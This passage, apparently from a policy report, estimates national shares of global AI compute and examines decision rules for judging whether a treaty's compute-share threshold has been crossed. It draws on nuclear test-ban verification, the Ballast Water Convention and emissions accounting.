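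Some errors are harder to express as an interval. The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025 (Pan and Chen, 2026, for Reuters). Chinese makers supplied nearly 41% of them, or 1.6 million, which fits the other estimates if Huawei made half of those. But IDC counted 2.2 million cards from Nvidia, while ChinaTalk counts only 1.5 million H20s from their launch to April 2025. IDC's figure probably includes weaker cards that Epoch AI leaves out. If the extra 700,000 cards were as fast as H20s, they would add half a percentage point to China's share.

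Huawei's chips may also be slower than the published specifications. If their real peak speed were 20% lower, China's share would fall by about 0.6 points. Epoch AI (2026) assigns every Huawei chip to China because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad. If 5% were exported, China's share would fall by less than 0.2 points. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have burned out, and smuggled ones may fail sooner because Nvidia won't service them. None of these errors alone would move China's share outside the 7 to 14% range.

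### The same calculation for November 2026

The newest data are less complete, so this version contains more guesswork. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 48 million H100e at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter were 2 million H100e, about 2.5 times its estimate for the same quarter of 2025, so at least one large supplier's shipments have grown at about that pace.

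| In China at the end of November 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Bought legally or made in China by the end of 2025 | 1,370,000 |
| Made by Huawei in 2026 | 600,000 |
| Made by smaller Chinese companies in 2026 | 150,000 |
| Smuggled, all years | 1,100,000 |
| Licensed H200s delivered to the mainland | 50,000 |
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 |
| Total | 3,870,000 |

The Huawei figure is halfway between the company's reported production plan and 4% of Nvidia's likely output. The smuggling figure assumes that smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, and the figure for smaller Chinese companies is a guess based on their past sales.

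China's share comes to 8.1%, or 6.8% without the chips in Hong Kong, so the decision whether to count one set of warehouses changes it by more than a percentage point. With Hong Kong included, the range is roughly 6 to 12.5% after allowing for errors in the estimates of smuggling, the world total and eleven months of projected growth. The range for the end of 2025 is about as wide, even though the data for that date are much better, because smuggling is still the largest source of error.

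The central figure is lower than the 9% for the end of 2025 because China has been getting a smaller share of new compute. On these assumptions, Huawei and smugglers together supplied roughly 4% of the compute the world added in 2026. The stockpile in Hong Kong offset part of the fall.

### Why the published shares differ

Published figures for China's share run from 5 to 18%, mostly because they define the share differently rather than because they disagree about how many chips China has. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, shows this using Epoch AI's ownership data, in which China's share is about 5% measured in H100e and 11.5% measured in gigawatts. The two figures are consistent if the average Chinese-owned chip does about 40% as much work per watt as the average chip owned elsewhere.

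The table compares the main figures with those from Epoch AI's explorer of chip imports.

| Estimate | US | China | Why it differs from the import figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports, 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | |
| Epoch AI, chips acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | | Date: new chips only, 6 points |
| Epoch AI, "frontier" capacity, end of 2025 | 75% | | Probably definition, partly offset by date |
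| Epoch AI, chip owners, end of 2025 | 71% | 5% | Coverage: five US companies; for China, no smuggled chips (3 points) or smaller makers (1 point) |
| Europe 2031, same ownership data in gigawatts | | 11% | Definition: power adds 6 points. Coverage: same gaps as the row above |
| Pilz and colleagues, large clusters, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | Definition: 16-bit speed adds 5 points for China and takes off 6 for the US. Coverage: only 10–20% of capacity |
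| ChinaTalk, compute available to Chinese users, end of 2025 | | 14% | Definition: rentals abroad add 5 points |
| Chinese government, end of 2025 | | 8% | Unknown, perhaps coverage |
| 何, number of chips | | 18% | Definition: counting slow chips as equal to fast ones adds 8 points |

Adding the missing chips to the ownership data raises China's share from just over 5% to about 9.5%. The remaining gap between the ownership and import figures is only half a percentage point, which would have to come from differences in date and measurement error.

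ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users had access to 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), which is 14% of the world's total, although ChinaTalk calls it about an eighth. About 1 million of these are rented abroad, and excluding them leaves China with 1.8 million, or 9%. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15%, but converting their figure from 16-bit speed to H100e lowers it to about 10%.

Estimates of China's share therefore run from about 8 to 10% when they cover all chips located in China, including smuggled ones, and measure them in H100 equivalents (H100e). The sources are less independent than this range suggests, because ChinaTalk takes its figures for Huawei and for legal Nvidia sales from Epoch AI.

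The cluster figure is the weakest. A Federal Reserve note using the same dataset up to July 2025 treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so much is hidden. If the dataset covered Chinese machines only half as well as those elsewhere, China's share would be 18% rather than 10%. The 10% figure may match the import data partly by luck.

The American figures are closer together, but that is also partly luck, because they measure different things. The 71% covers five companies, including their data centres abroad, while the 72% covers every chip in the United States, whoever owns it.

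Counting data centres is even less useful. Stanford HAI reports that the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. That would leave China with fewer than 543, but according to official Chinese figures, it had 633 large ones alone in 2023. The two counts must use different definitions or have very different coverage of China.

### An interval that may be too wide

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for all the compute Chinese users could access, or 9 to 24% of the world total. Adding up the low ends of its four components, and then the high ends, gives almost exactly the same range.

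| H100e | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Sum | 1,749,000 | 2,842,000 | 4,815,000 |

All four are unlikely to be at the bottom of their ranges at once. If the errors are independent, the range narrows to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11 to 20%. But some of the errors may be linked. Companies that can't buy smuggled chips may rent more abroad, so an error in the smuggling estimate could partly offset an error in the rental estimate.

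ChinaTalk's estimate also has support from a colleague, who separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e, and they shared their results only after finishing. Even so, ChinaTalk claims to be confident only to within an order of magnitude, which is much less precise than its 90% range implies. Both estimates include rented compute, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many chips are in China.

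### Smaller holders

By the same formula, if a country has 1% of the world's compute, the percentage error in its share is almost as large as the percentage error in its chip count. Its chips may also be harder to count, because a single re-exporter or new building can account for a large part of the country's total.

Malaysia has the first problem. If the $6.45 billion of processors it imported in the first four months of 2025 were all Blackwells and all stayed, they came to about 320,000 H100e, or 1.6% of the world's stock at the end of that year. Juniewicz found a gap between Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25 worth about half that amount. If servers worth as much as the gap went on to China and the rest of the imports contained H100s, Malaysia kept under 100,000 H100e from those four months, or 0.5%. Imports in other months would raise both figures and probably reduce the ratio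 between them.

China's share would change by less than a percentage point in either case, but Malaysia could lose half of its total. If the treaty assigned chips by who uses them, Malaysia would also lose many of its remaining chips, because ChinaTalk names a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor as the biggest variable in its estimate of Chinese rentals.

In the Gulf states, a single new site can sharply change a country's share. Humain, a Saudi company, plans to start with 18,000 Blackwell chips at one site, equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the rest of Saudi Arabia's compute came to 0.1%, opening that site would triple the country's share, and an estimator would need to know the month it opened.

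The later a planned site is due, the harder it is to estimate how many chips it will hold. Epoch AI lists a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi at 20 million H100e, as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. It based this estimate on the campus's stated power and completion date, and marks it as very rough. The estimate works out to 4,000 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,700 for a planned site in South Korea due two years earlier. Including plans like these in a national share would make the error many times larger than the country's present holdings.

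Japan should be easier to estimate because it probably keeps most of the chips it imports, so customs records can give its total fairly directly. Epoch AI describes Japan, Germany and France as marginal in its data on clusters, and even that may overstate their shares, because their state-owned supercomputers are well documented and so more likely to be counted.

For Europe as a whole, Europe 2031 assumes a share of about 5%, down from the 6 to 7% that analysts reported for early 2025. Its own list of sites implies a share of about 3%. Europe 2031 expects European data centres to reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year and would have 66 by the end if capacity grew 2.2-fold, the annual rate that Europe 2031 reports. The list leaves out sites below 10 megawatts and the AI chips in general-purpose data centres, which could explain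 the difference between 3% and 5%, or the 5% could be too high.

The forecast's figure for Europe includes Norway and the United Kingdom, which are not in the European Union. Norway is forecast to have 9% of Europe's compute in 2031. If the EU states joined a treaty as a group, calculating their share would require subtracting both countries' compute from the European total.

A poor estimate for one small country hardly affects the combined share of a treaty's members. Suppose ten members each have an estimated 1% of global AI compute, give or take half a percentage point. If the errors are independent, the combined share is 10%, give or take 1.6 points. If all ten estimates are half a point too high for the same reason, such as unrecorded re-exports to one large non-member, the combined error is 5 points. Estimators should therefore worry most about errors that affect several small countries'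 estimates in the same way.

### How quickly a share goes out of date

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the trend has lasted long enough for the total stock to grow at the same rate, the fraction of today's compute that the world added in the last *m* months is

$$f = 1 - 2^{-m/9}$$

A count that is six months old therefore misses 37% of the chips that now exist. The share changes only if the new chips went to different countries from the old ones:

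$$S_{\text{now}} - S_{\text{old}} = f \times (s_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}})$$

Here *s*<sub>new</sub> is the country's share of the chips added since the count. The table gives the change in percentage points when the new share differs from the old one by 6 points, like the American 78% and 72%, and when it differs by 20 points.

| Age of the count | New chips missed | Gap of 6 points | Gap of 20 points |
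|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 37% | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 12 months | 60% | 3.6 | 12.1 |

Recent history fits the first case. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American cloud and internet companies raised their share from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% in the last quarter of 2025, or about 2.3 points every six months.

A 20-point gap between a group's share of existing compute and its share of new chips would require a sudden change in who can buy chips. Suppose a group of countries with 82% of the world's compute got only 62% of the new chips, because its companies slowed their purchases in expectation of a treaty while others hurried to buy. Within six months the group's share would fall to about 75%, but the latest published data might still show 82%.

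The six-month results also depend on the growth rate. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports faster growth since 2022, and at that rate a six-month-old count would miss 45% of the chips. At the 2.2-fold annual growth that Europe 2031 reports, it would miss 33%. For a gap of 6 points, the drift is therefore 2.0 to 2.7 points.

Combining counts of different ages is much worse. If the American count is three months older than the count for everyone else, it is 21% too low by comparison, and a true share of 72% appears as 67%. If China's count is three months older than the world total, a true share of 10% appears as 7.9%. An estimator can avoid this by setting one date for every country and discarding newer data, though the total will then be older.

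The delay between a chip's sale and its arrival can cause a milder version of the same mistake. Epoch AI counts many chips when the designer delivers them to a server maker, which may take weeks to ship the finished machine. If that took a month, about 7% of the world's compute would be in the sales total but not yet in any buyer's country. Dividing American holdings from customs records by that total would lower the American share from 72% to 67%. Dividing by the sum of all countries' holdings instead would avoid the error, as long as the delay was similar everywhere.

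The import explorer was already out of date when it appeared in late October 2026, since the latest additions that 何 reports from it are for the first half of the year. Over the next four months, the world added about a quarter of its current stock. An estimator can update the shares by assuming that new chips keep going to the same countries, but that assumption introduces error too. If the American share of new chips could be from 73 to 83%, the updated American share is uncertain by about 1.3 points after four months and 1.9 after six.

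## Judging whether a threshold has been crossed

Suppose a treaty body estimates that the members hold 82% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 77 to 87%. If the threshold is 80%, the body still has to decide whether the members have reached it. It could find that they hold the required share when they don't (a false trigger), or that they fall short when they actually hold it (a missed trigger).

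After a false trigger, members stop building while outsiders hold more compute than they agreed to tolerate. If the members' true share is 76%, outsiders have 24% of the world's compute instead of at most 20%. That probably makes little difference to the safety of the slowdown. The legal consequence could be worse, because a government that regretted joining could argue that its obligations never began.

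A missed trigger lets the race continue among states that have all agreed to stop it. If AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the world would have about 27% more of it by the time a new count corrected the mistake three months later. A government that thinks superintelligence is close will worry more about a missed trigger, while one that suspects outsiders of hiding chips will worry more about a false one.

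If a false trigger does harm *F* and a missed trigger does harm *M*, the body should declare the threshold met when the probability that it has been met is above *F*/(*F* + *M*). A government that thinks a false trigger is four times as bad as a missed one should therefore require a probability above 80%, while one that thinks a missed trigger is four times as bad should require only 20%. States that agree on the compute estimates can still disagree about whether to declare the threshold met.

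### Three decision rules

Laboratories have the same problem when they test a product against a legal limit. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes the standard guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), also called JCGM 106. Three of the decision rules it describes would suit a treaty.

The simplest rule, known as "simple acceptance", compares the central estimate with the threshold and ignores the error range. It is also called "shared risk" because both sides accept the consequences of mistakes. When the estimate is very close to the threshold, the finding has about a 50% chance of being wrong, so laboratories that use the rule usually also set a maximum measurement error. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body for laboratories, explains why simple acceptance alone is not a valid decision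 rule.

Another rule requires a stated probability that the true share is at or above the threshold. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability is

$$\Pr(S \geq T) = \Phi\left(\frac{\hat{S} - T}{u}\right)$$

where *Ŝ* is the estimated share, *T* is the threshold, *u* is the standard deviation of the error and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so an interval of plus or minus 5 points means that *u* is about 3 points. An estimate of 82% is then two-thirds of a standard deviation above an 80% threshold, which gives a probability of 74%.

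The remaining rule requires the estimate to exceed the threshold by a margin, called a guard band. In OIML's example, police measure speed with a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue a ticket only if they measure 107 km/h or more. For a trigger, the margin is a multiple of *u*. If *u* is 3 points, the margin is about 4 points for 90% confidence, 5 for 95% and 7 for 99%.

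The table applies these rules to the estimate of 82% and a threshold of 80%.

| Rule | What the estimate gives | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of at least 80% | 82% | Yes |
| Probability of at least 70% | 74% | Yes |
| Probability of at least 95% | 74% | No |
| Guard band of 1 point (estimate of at least 81%) | 82% | Yes |
| Guard band of 5 points (estimate of at least 85%) | 82% | No |

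Requiring a 95% probability is equivalent to requiring a 5-point guard band only while the error range stays the same. If better records narrowed the 90% interval to 1.6 points either way, the probability that members with an estimated 82% had met the threshold would rise to 98%. They would meet the probability rule but not a guard band that the treaty had fixed at 5 points.

A probability rule gives members a reason to open their records. It also gives an outsider a way to block the treaty by refusing to share data, which widens the interval and lowers the probability. A fixed guard band is harder to manipulate this way, but it has to be wide enough for the worst data the body expects to use.

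Guard bands also cause missed triggers. In one of OIML's examples, a factory inspects resistors using a narrow guard band. This cuts the share of its shipped resistors that are faulty from 10% to about 1%, but 7 of every 16 it rejects are good. If the parties to a treaty feared missed triggers more than false ones, they could put the guard band below the threshold instead, and treat 80% as met at any estimate above 75%.

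The body making the judgment can delay a yes-or-no decision and measure again, an option that OIML mentions. The treaty could define three findings (met, not met and undecided), with an undecided finding leading to a new count.

If one count that reaches the threshold is enough to trigger the treaty, repeated counting raises the chance of a false trigger. Suppose the true share is 78%, the threshold is 80% and the body uses the central estimate. Each count then has about a 25% chance of a false trigger. Over four quarterly counts with independent errors, the chance of at least one is 69%. Requiring two counts in a row to reach the threshold would reduce it to 16%. The real difference would be smaller, because an error in estimating chip prices or smuggling would affect every count in the same way.

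### Testing four thresholds

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Suppose the American count could be wrong by 10% either way, the Chinese count by 35% because of smuggling, and the count for all other countries by 30%. If those errors are independent, the 90% interval is about 67 to 77% for the United States and 7 to 13% for China.

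Adding the US and Chinese intervals together would overstate the error in the combined share. A chip in China that the estimator credits to the United States makes the US share too high and the Chinese share too low, but leaves the sum correct. The combined share is wrong only if the share of all other countries is wrong. On these assumptions, the combined share is 82%, with an interval of 77 to 87%.

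Europe would add about 5 points, the share that Europe 2031 assumes for a group that includes Britain and Norway, bringing the total to 87%. Suppose also, only for illustration, that Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hold 8 of the remaining 13 points. The table gives the probability that each group's true share is at or above each threshold.

| Members | Estimate and 90% interval | 60% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
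|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% (67–77%) | over 99% | 16% | under 1% | under 1% |
| United States and China | 82% (77–87%) | over 99% | 99% | 74% | under 1% |
| United States, China and Europe | 87% (83–91%) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 11% |
| The same, with the six other states | 95% (93–97%) | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Only three of the sixteen combinations are undecided at 95% confidence: the United States alone at 75%, the United States and China at 80%, and those two with Europe at 90%. Each estimate is within three percentage points of the threshold.

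As more states join, fewer chips remain in the hands of non-members. Those chips are the main source of error, so the uncertainty interval narrows. This makes a 90% threshold easier to judge than it might seem, but only once nearly every large holder has joined.

These results depend most on the assumed 30% error for other countries. If that error were 60%, the probability that the United States and China together hold at least 75% would fall from 99% to about 90%, too low for a rule that requires 95%. The finding that the United States alone holds at least 60% is more robust. The United States would also pass that threshold if the treaty counted chips by owner, because five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

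The 75% threshold is badly placed because the United States could come to meet it alone. The US share is rising, and would reach about 77% by the end of 2027 if the country kept acquiring 78% of new compute. The probability that it had met the threshold alone would then be 74%, up from 16%, even if no other state had joined and the count had become no more accurate.

### Smuggling between members and outsiders

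Smuggling chips between members doesn't change their combined share, but smuggling them from an outsider to a member raises it and can determine whether the members meet an 80% threshold. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI compute. If an estimator had credited all of these chips to outsiders when members actually held them, correcting the mistake would raise the members' share from 82% to 85%, and the probability that they had met the threshold from 74% to 95%.

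Epoch AI's 90% interval for smuggling equals 1.3% to 7.3% of a world total of 22 million H100e. Its median estimate is 3% of that total and would be 3.9% of Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million.

The actual correction should be much smaller. SemiAnalysis believes re-exports from the United States are the largest source, and those cancel out. The best outside evidence of smuggling is the gap Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian trade records, which is worth 0.4 to 0.7 points at AI server prices.

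If China stays out of the treaty, correcting for smuggled chips lowers the members' share of compute instead of raising it. Suppose every other country joins and the members have an estimated 90% of the world's compute. If 3% of the world's compute is in chips that were smuggled to China but are still recorded in member countries, the members' true share is 87%. A treaty body therefore needs to know where smuggled chips came from as well as how many there are, and it has to redo the calculation whenever a state joins.

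### Where a threshold can sit

OIML points out that the risk of a wrong decision depends on what is being measured as well as on the instrument. If a factory rarely makes parts close to the limit, even a crude gauge will sort them correctly. The same applies to compute shares because the United States holds such a large one. For any threshold between 33% and 67%, its decision to join or stay out determines whether the threshold is met, even allowing for the error range.

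Today's estimates are therefore good enough for a threshold of 50 or 60%. But such a threshold is only an indirect way of naming the United States, and it gives an American government no assurance about China.

At 95% confidence, 77% is the only threshold that separates the United States' share from the combined share of the United States and China, because the top of the first interval meets the bottom of the second there. This threshold would stop working within about a year if the American share kept rising, and crossing it wouldn't guarantee that China had joined.

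For the share threshold alone to make China's membership necessary, it would have to be about 93%, because China's share could be as low as about 7%, the bottom of its interval. At that threshold, a few mid-sized countries could block the treaty by staying out, which would give each of them great bargaining power.

A simpler treaty would require the United States and China to join and set a minimum share of global compute for all members combined. A 75% minimum would be easy to judge but would add nothing, since the two countries almost certainly hold that much already. An 85% minimum would matter. With the present error range of about 4 points, members would need an estimated share of 89% to satisfy a rule requiring 95% confidence that they had reached 85%. The United States, China and Europe would need partners with another two percentage points of global compute.

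The result is somewhat discouraging for a compute-share trigger, because errors in current estimates matter when the trigger depends on how many smaller holders are enough. They don't matter if the threshold only restates which large countries have joined.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Both countries said they would respect the limit, but the treaty remained unratified for years, partly because American senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

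American seismologists estimated the yield of a Soviet nuclear test from its seismic waves. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, reports that people often described these estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. An estimate of 150 kilotons meant a 95% chance that the true yield was between 75 and 300 kilotons. To be 95% confident that a single test had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, seismologists would have needed an estimate of about 270 kilotons.

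Bias caused more trouble than this random error. Seismologists had worked out the relationship between wave size and yield mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot and possibly partly molten rock absorbs much of the energy. The main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on cold, solid rock that transmits the waves strongly. A Soviet explosion therefore looked much larger than an American one of the same yield.

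The Carter administration began correcting for this in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presents the correction as a political decision to avoid confronting Moscow, one that lowered estimates of around 300 kilotons until the tests complied with the treaty. Within a year, according to the article, Soviet tests again appeared to reach twice the limit. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation".

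Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that the accusations of Soviet tests above the 150-kiloton limit were wrong and came from not allowing properly for the geology. The Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have had central estimates above 150 kilotons, but roughly the same number of American tests also did when seismologists applied the same methods to them. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of the estimates will be above the limit. All of the estimates were within the range expected from countries that kept to the limit.

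The geological evidence for the correction was strong, and the critics were probably wrong about Soviet cheating. But their suspicion is understandable, because the American government changed its method after seeing results it found awkward, and the new method no longer produced those results.

Better statistics alone didn't settle the dispute. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, which measures an explosion with an electrical cable in a hole drilled beside it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which the cable shorts out shows the yield to within a factor of about 1.3. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, the remote seismic methods weren't accurate enough for effective verification. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could match CORRTEX if the two countries calibrated the test sites with explosions of known yield.

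In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. This let experts from both sides assess the methods before the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was ratified (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). The governments then agreed on a new verification protocol, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. Relations between them had also improved greatly by then, so the experiments don't fully explain the outcome.

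The test ban also tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, under what van der Vink and Paine call the "whoops" clause. That allowance works for a limit that a country has to respect many times, but a trigger operates only once, so it needs its tolerance in the decision rule.

A compute threshold is also harder to judge than the test ban's limit, because a state that hides chips to avoid triggering the treaty has to succeed only until the count is over. A country planning to cheat on the test ban couldn't rely on random error, since each extra test above the limit made it more likely that one would look like a clear violation.

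### A convention that missed by less than half a point

The Ballast Water Management Convention, which aims to stop ships from spreading invasive species, had a trigger much like a compute-share threshold. It required ratification by 30 states that together had at least 35% of the world's merchant shipping tonnage.

Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified it in November 2015, bringing the number of states to 47. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) gets its tonnage figures from the company IHS Maritime & Trade. In December, IMO (2015) said the latest figures, some of them unverified, suggested that the members might have passed 35% "by a very small margin". Some fleets had also grown or shrunk since June. The secretary-general ordered a full check of the tonnage as it stood when the three states ratified.

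The check showed that the members had at most 34.56%, according to IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications*. Seatrade Maritime reports that Indonesia's fleet was smaller than its documents showed. The condition was met in September 2016, when Finland joined as the 52nd party and brought the total to 35.1441% (IMO, 2016). The convention took effect a year later.

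The members had therefore missed the threshold by at least 0.44 percentage points, then later passed it by 0.14. If the IMO had trusted the unverified figures, the convention could have taken effect on 24 November 2016, about nine months too early.

The central-estimate rule worked here because each ship has a recorded tonnage, so the IMO could correct the total by checking records, though this took weeks. Nobody has such records for AI chips, and the number of chips is growing much faster than the fleet. If AI compute doubles every nine months, about 14% of the stock is less than two months old. When a group's share of new chips is 6 points above its share of old ones, two months of growth raise its total share by 0.9 points, more than either margin in the ballast water case.

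An AI treaty should copy the IMO's decision to fix the date of the count. If the body calculated the shares as of the day the last state joined, purchases made while it was checking couldn't change the result. The convention's year-long delay before taking effect gives time to find mistakes, but it would be harder to copy because the world's AI compute could grow 2.6-fold in that time.

### Emission targets and the choice of method

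Climate researchers have studied what happens when the error is as large as the change a treaty requires. Under the Kyoto Protocol, many industrialised countries promised to change their greenhouse gas emissions by a few per cent, while the uncertainty in their national totals was often about as large. In 2010 Matthias Jonas and colleagues compared six techniques for judging such targets under uncertainty. The techniques gave different results, so whether a country could claim to have complied could depend on which one was used.

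One of these techniques, undershooting, is a guard band for emissions. A country has to bring its estimated emissions far enough below its target that its true emissions are unlikely to exceed it. Suppose the target is 92 units and the estimate is 91, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 5. The country complies on the central estimate, but the estimate would have to fall to 87 to give 95% confidence that true emissions are within the target.

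A rule like this is hardest on countries with poor data, which have to make larger cuts to prove compliance. This may encourage them to keep better records or discourage them from joining. A compute treaty would have the same difficulty with countries like Malaysia, whose estimated share depends on uncertain re-export figures. Applying the guard band to the members' combined share instead of to each country's would avoid penalising individual countries for poor data.

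Jonas and colleagues' comparison also shows why states should agree on the rule before they see the numbers. Once a government knows which rules 82% passes, it will argue for the one that gives the answer it wants.

### Convincing a state that would lose

The finding has to convince the governments that dislike it. China might accept a treaty in principle and then object when the trigger obliges it to stop building. An American government might be angry if the body decided that the members had fallen one percentage point short of the threshold.

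Open data would let a government check the estimate for mistakes itself. Epoch AI publishes much of its data and method, but Beijing can't check American export licences or the data that SemiAnalysis sells. A treaty body might have to leave such evidence out of the central calculation, even if that makes the estimate less accurate. It could still use the evidence to decide whether to count again.

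Agreement between independent estimates would also help. The Office of Technology Assessment calculates that combining three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, gives a result accurate to a factor of 1.5. But this reduces only random error. If all three methods share a bias, as happened when seismologists estimated the yields of Soviet nuclear tests using a calibration from Nevada, combining them does not remove it.

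Most current estimates of national compute shares rely on Epoch AI's data, so they are not very independent of one another. An estimate by Chinese researchers, using the same definitions but their own sources, would do more to persuade Beijing than another American one. If the Chinese estimate put China's share at 8% and the American estimate put it at 10%, a threshold set outside that range would produce the same finding with both.

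Fixing the method in advance protects the body from the charge that the Carter administration faced. The treaty would have to specify how to assign chips to countries, which unit and date to use, how to treat stored and smuggled chips, and how to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. The two sides could then run the whole calculation on an earlier year's data, before anyone knew which countries would join. The method will still need some corrections later, as new chips and smuggling routes appear. An agreed procedure for corrections would at least prevent one government from making them alone.

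An estimate can have a small statistical error and still be unfit for use. OIML's rules assume that the quantity has essentially one true value and that the estimator has already corrected for known biases. A country's compute share doesn't have essentially one true value until the treaty defines what the share is.

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States 75% of "frontier" compute and China 15%. Their combined share would meet a 90% threshold on the central estimate. Epoch AI's customs-based figures put their combined share at 82%, well short of the threshold. Even if both estimates were accurate to within one point, the findings would conflict because the figures measure different sets of chips.

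Even a well-defined and accurate share might not persuade everyone. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that verification is partly political, because the certainty a government demands depends on how much it values the treaty and how likely it thinks cheating is. A government that wants the treaty may accept 74% certainty, while one that regrets signing may find 99% too low. But smaller errors make bad-faith objections harder to sustain. A state can dispute a two-point margin by pointing to real uncertainty about smuggling, but to dispute a 20-point margin it has to explain where millions of chips are.

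The Office of Technology Assessment recommended starting with a limit that both sides could already monitor with high confidence, then tightening it as they gained experience. A compute treaty could do the same. Once members together held an estimated 60% of the world's compute, they could begin exchanging records and allowing joint counts, which would do little harm if the estimate was wrong. The obligation to stop building could take effect at a higher share, which members would estimate using data they had collected together.

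## What would make the estimates more precise

The United States and China hold an estimated 82% of the world's AI compute, give or take about 5 percentage points. That range assumes errors of 10% in the American count, 35% in the Chinese count and 30% in the count for everyone else. The table shows how much the range would narrow if someone learned one of these counts exactly.

| What becomes known exactly | Error in the combined share of 82% |
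|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 points either way |
| All chips in the United States and China | 4.4 points |
| The world total | 4.5 points |
| Both | None |

The estimates would be much more precise if we knew both the world total of AI chips and the number in the United States and China. Either number alone would help little. Most of the error comes from uncertainty about how many chips other countries hold, which an exact count of American and Chinese chips would not reduce. With the world total as well, we could subtract to find the number held elsewhere, without counting chips in Malaysia or the Gulf. Chip makers could supply the world total, and governments could declare what their own countries hold.

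### Sales reports from the chip makers

Confidential sales reports from chipmakers would be the easiest improvement. Each chipmaker knows how many chips of each model it shipped in a quarter, who bought them and where they went. A treaty body would need those figures but not the prices, which are what companies most want to hide.

Outsiders must infer the number of chips from revenue, so the world total could be off by about 15% either way. A single figure from a chip's maker can correct a large mistake, as Amazon's did for Trainium2.

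If the six makers that Epoch AI tracks all reported, the remaining error would come mostly from smaller designers, which supply less than 10% of the world's compute, and from chips that have failed or are still in transit. Many of the smaller designers are American or Chinese, so the US and Chinese governments could make them report too. It then seems possible to estimate the world total to within about 2%, and the first reports could arrive within a quarter.

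A chipmaker could lie about how many chips it made, but TSMC also knows how many it packaged for each customer. Huawei is harder to check because it and its main supplier, SMIC, are both in China. If the world total is 48 million H100e and Huawei hid 1 million H100e of its chips, the combined American and Chinese share would look about 0.4 percentage points too low.

Sales reports are less reliable about where chips end up. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Nvidia has begun to look further down this chain by asking neoclouds, companies that rent out AI chips, for their customer lists before allocating any chips to them (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

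### Declarations and a register of serial numbers

A declaration would list a state's data centres and the number of chips of each model in them. Companies already track their servers for accounting and maintenance, so a government with the legal power to ask could probably compile the list within six months. The list would be less complete for small sites and for owners who bought smuggled chips.

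Totals alone don't show whether two states have declared the same chips. If Singapore declares 20,000 chips because a Singaporean company owns them, and Malaysia declares the same chips because they are in Johor, the sum is 20,000 too high. A register of serial numbers would expose the duplicates. The maker would register each chip when selling it, and every later owner would record the transfer and the new location.

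A register would also show which chips have disappeared. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the US Bureau of Industry and Security has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). A register would at least give investigators a missing chip's last known owner to question.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* warns that it is difficult to track millions of individual chips through each step of production and shipping. A treaty register could skip most of those steps, since it would only need to record each chip's sale and place of installation. It could also start with new chips, which would make up most of the world's compute within a year if recent growth continued.

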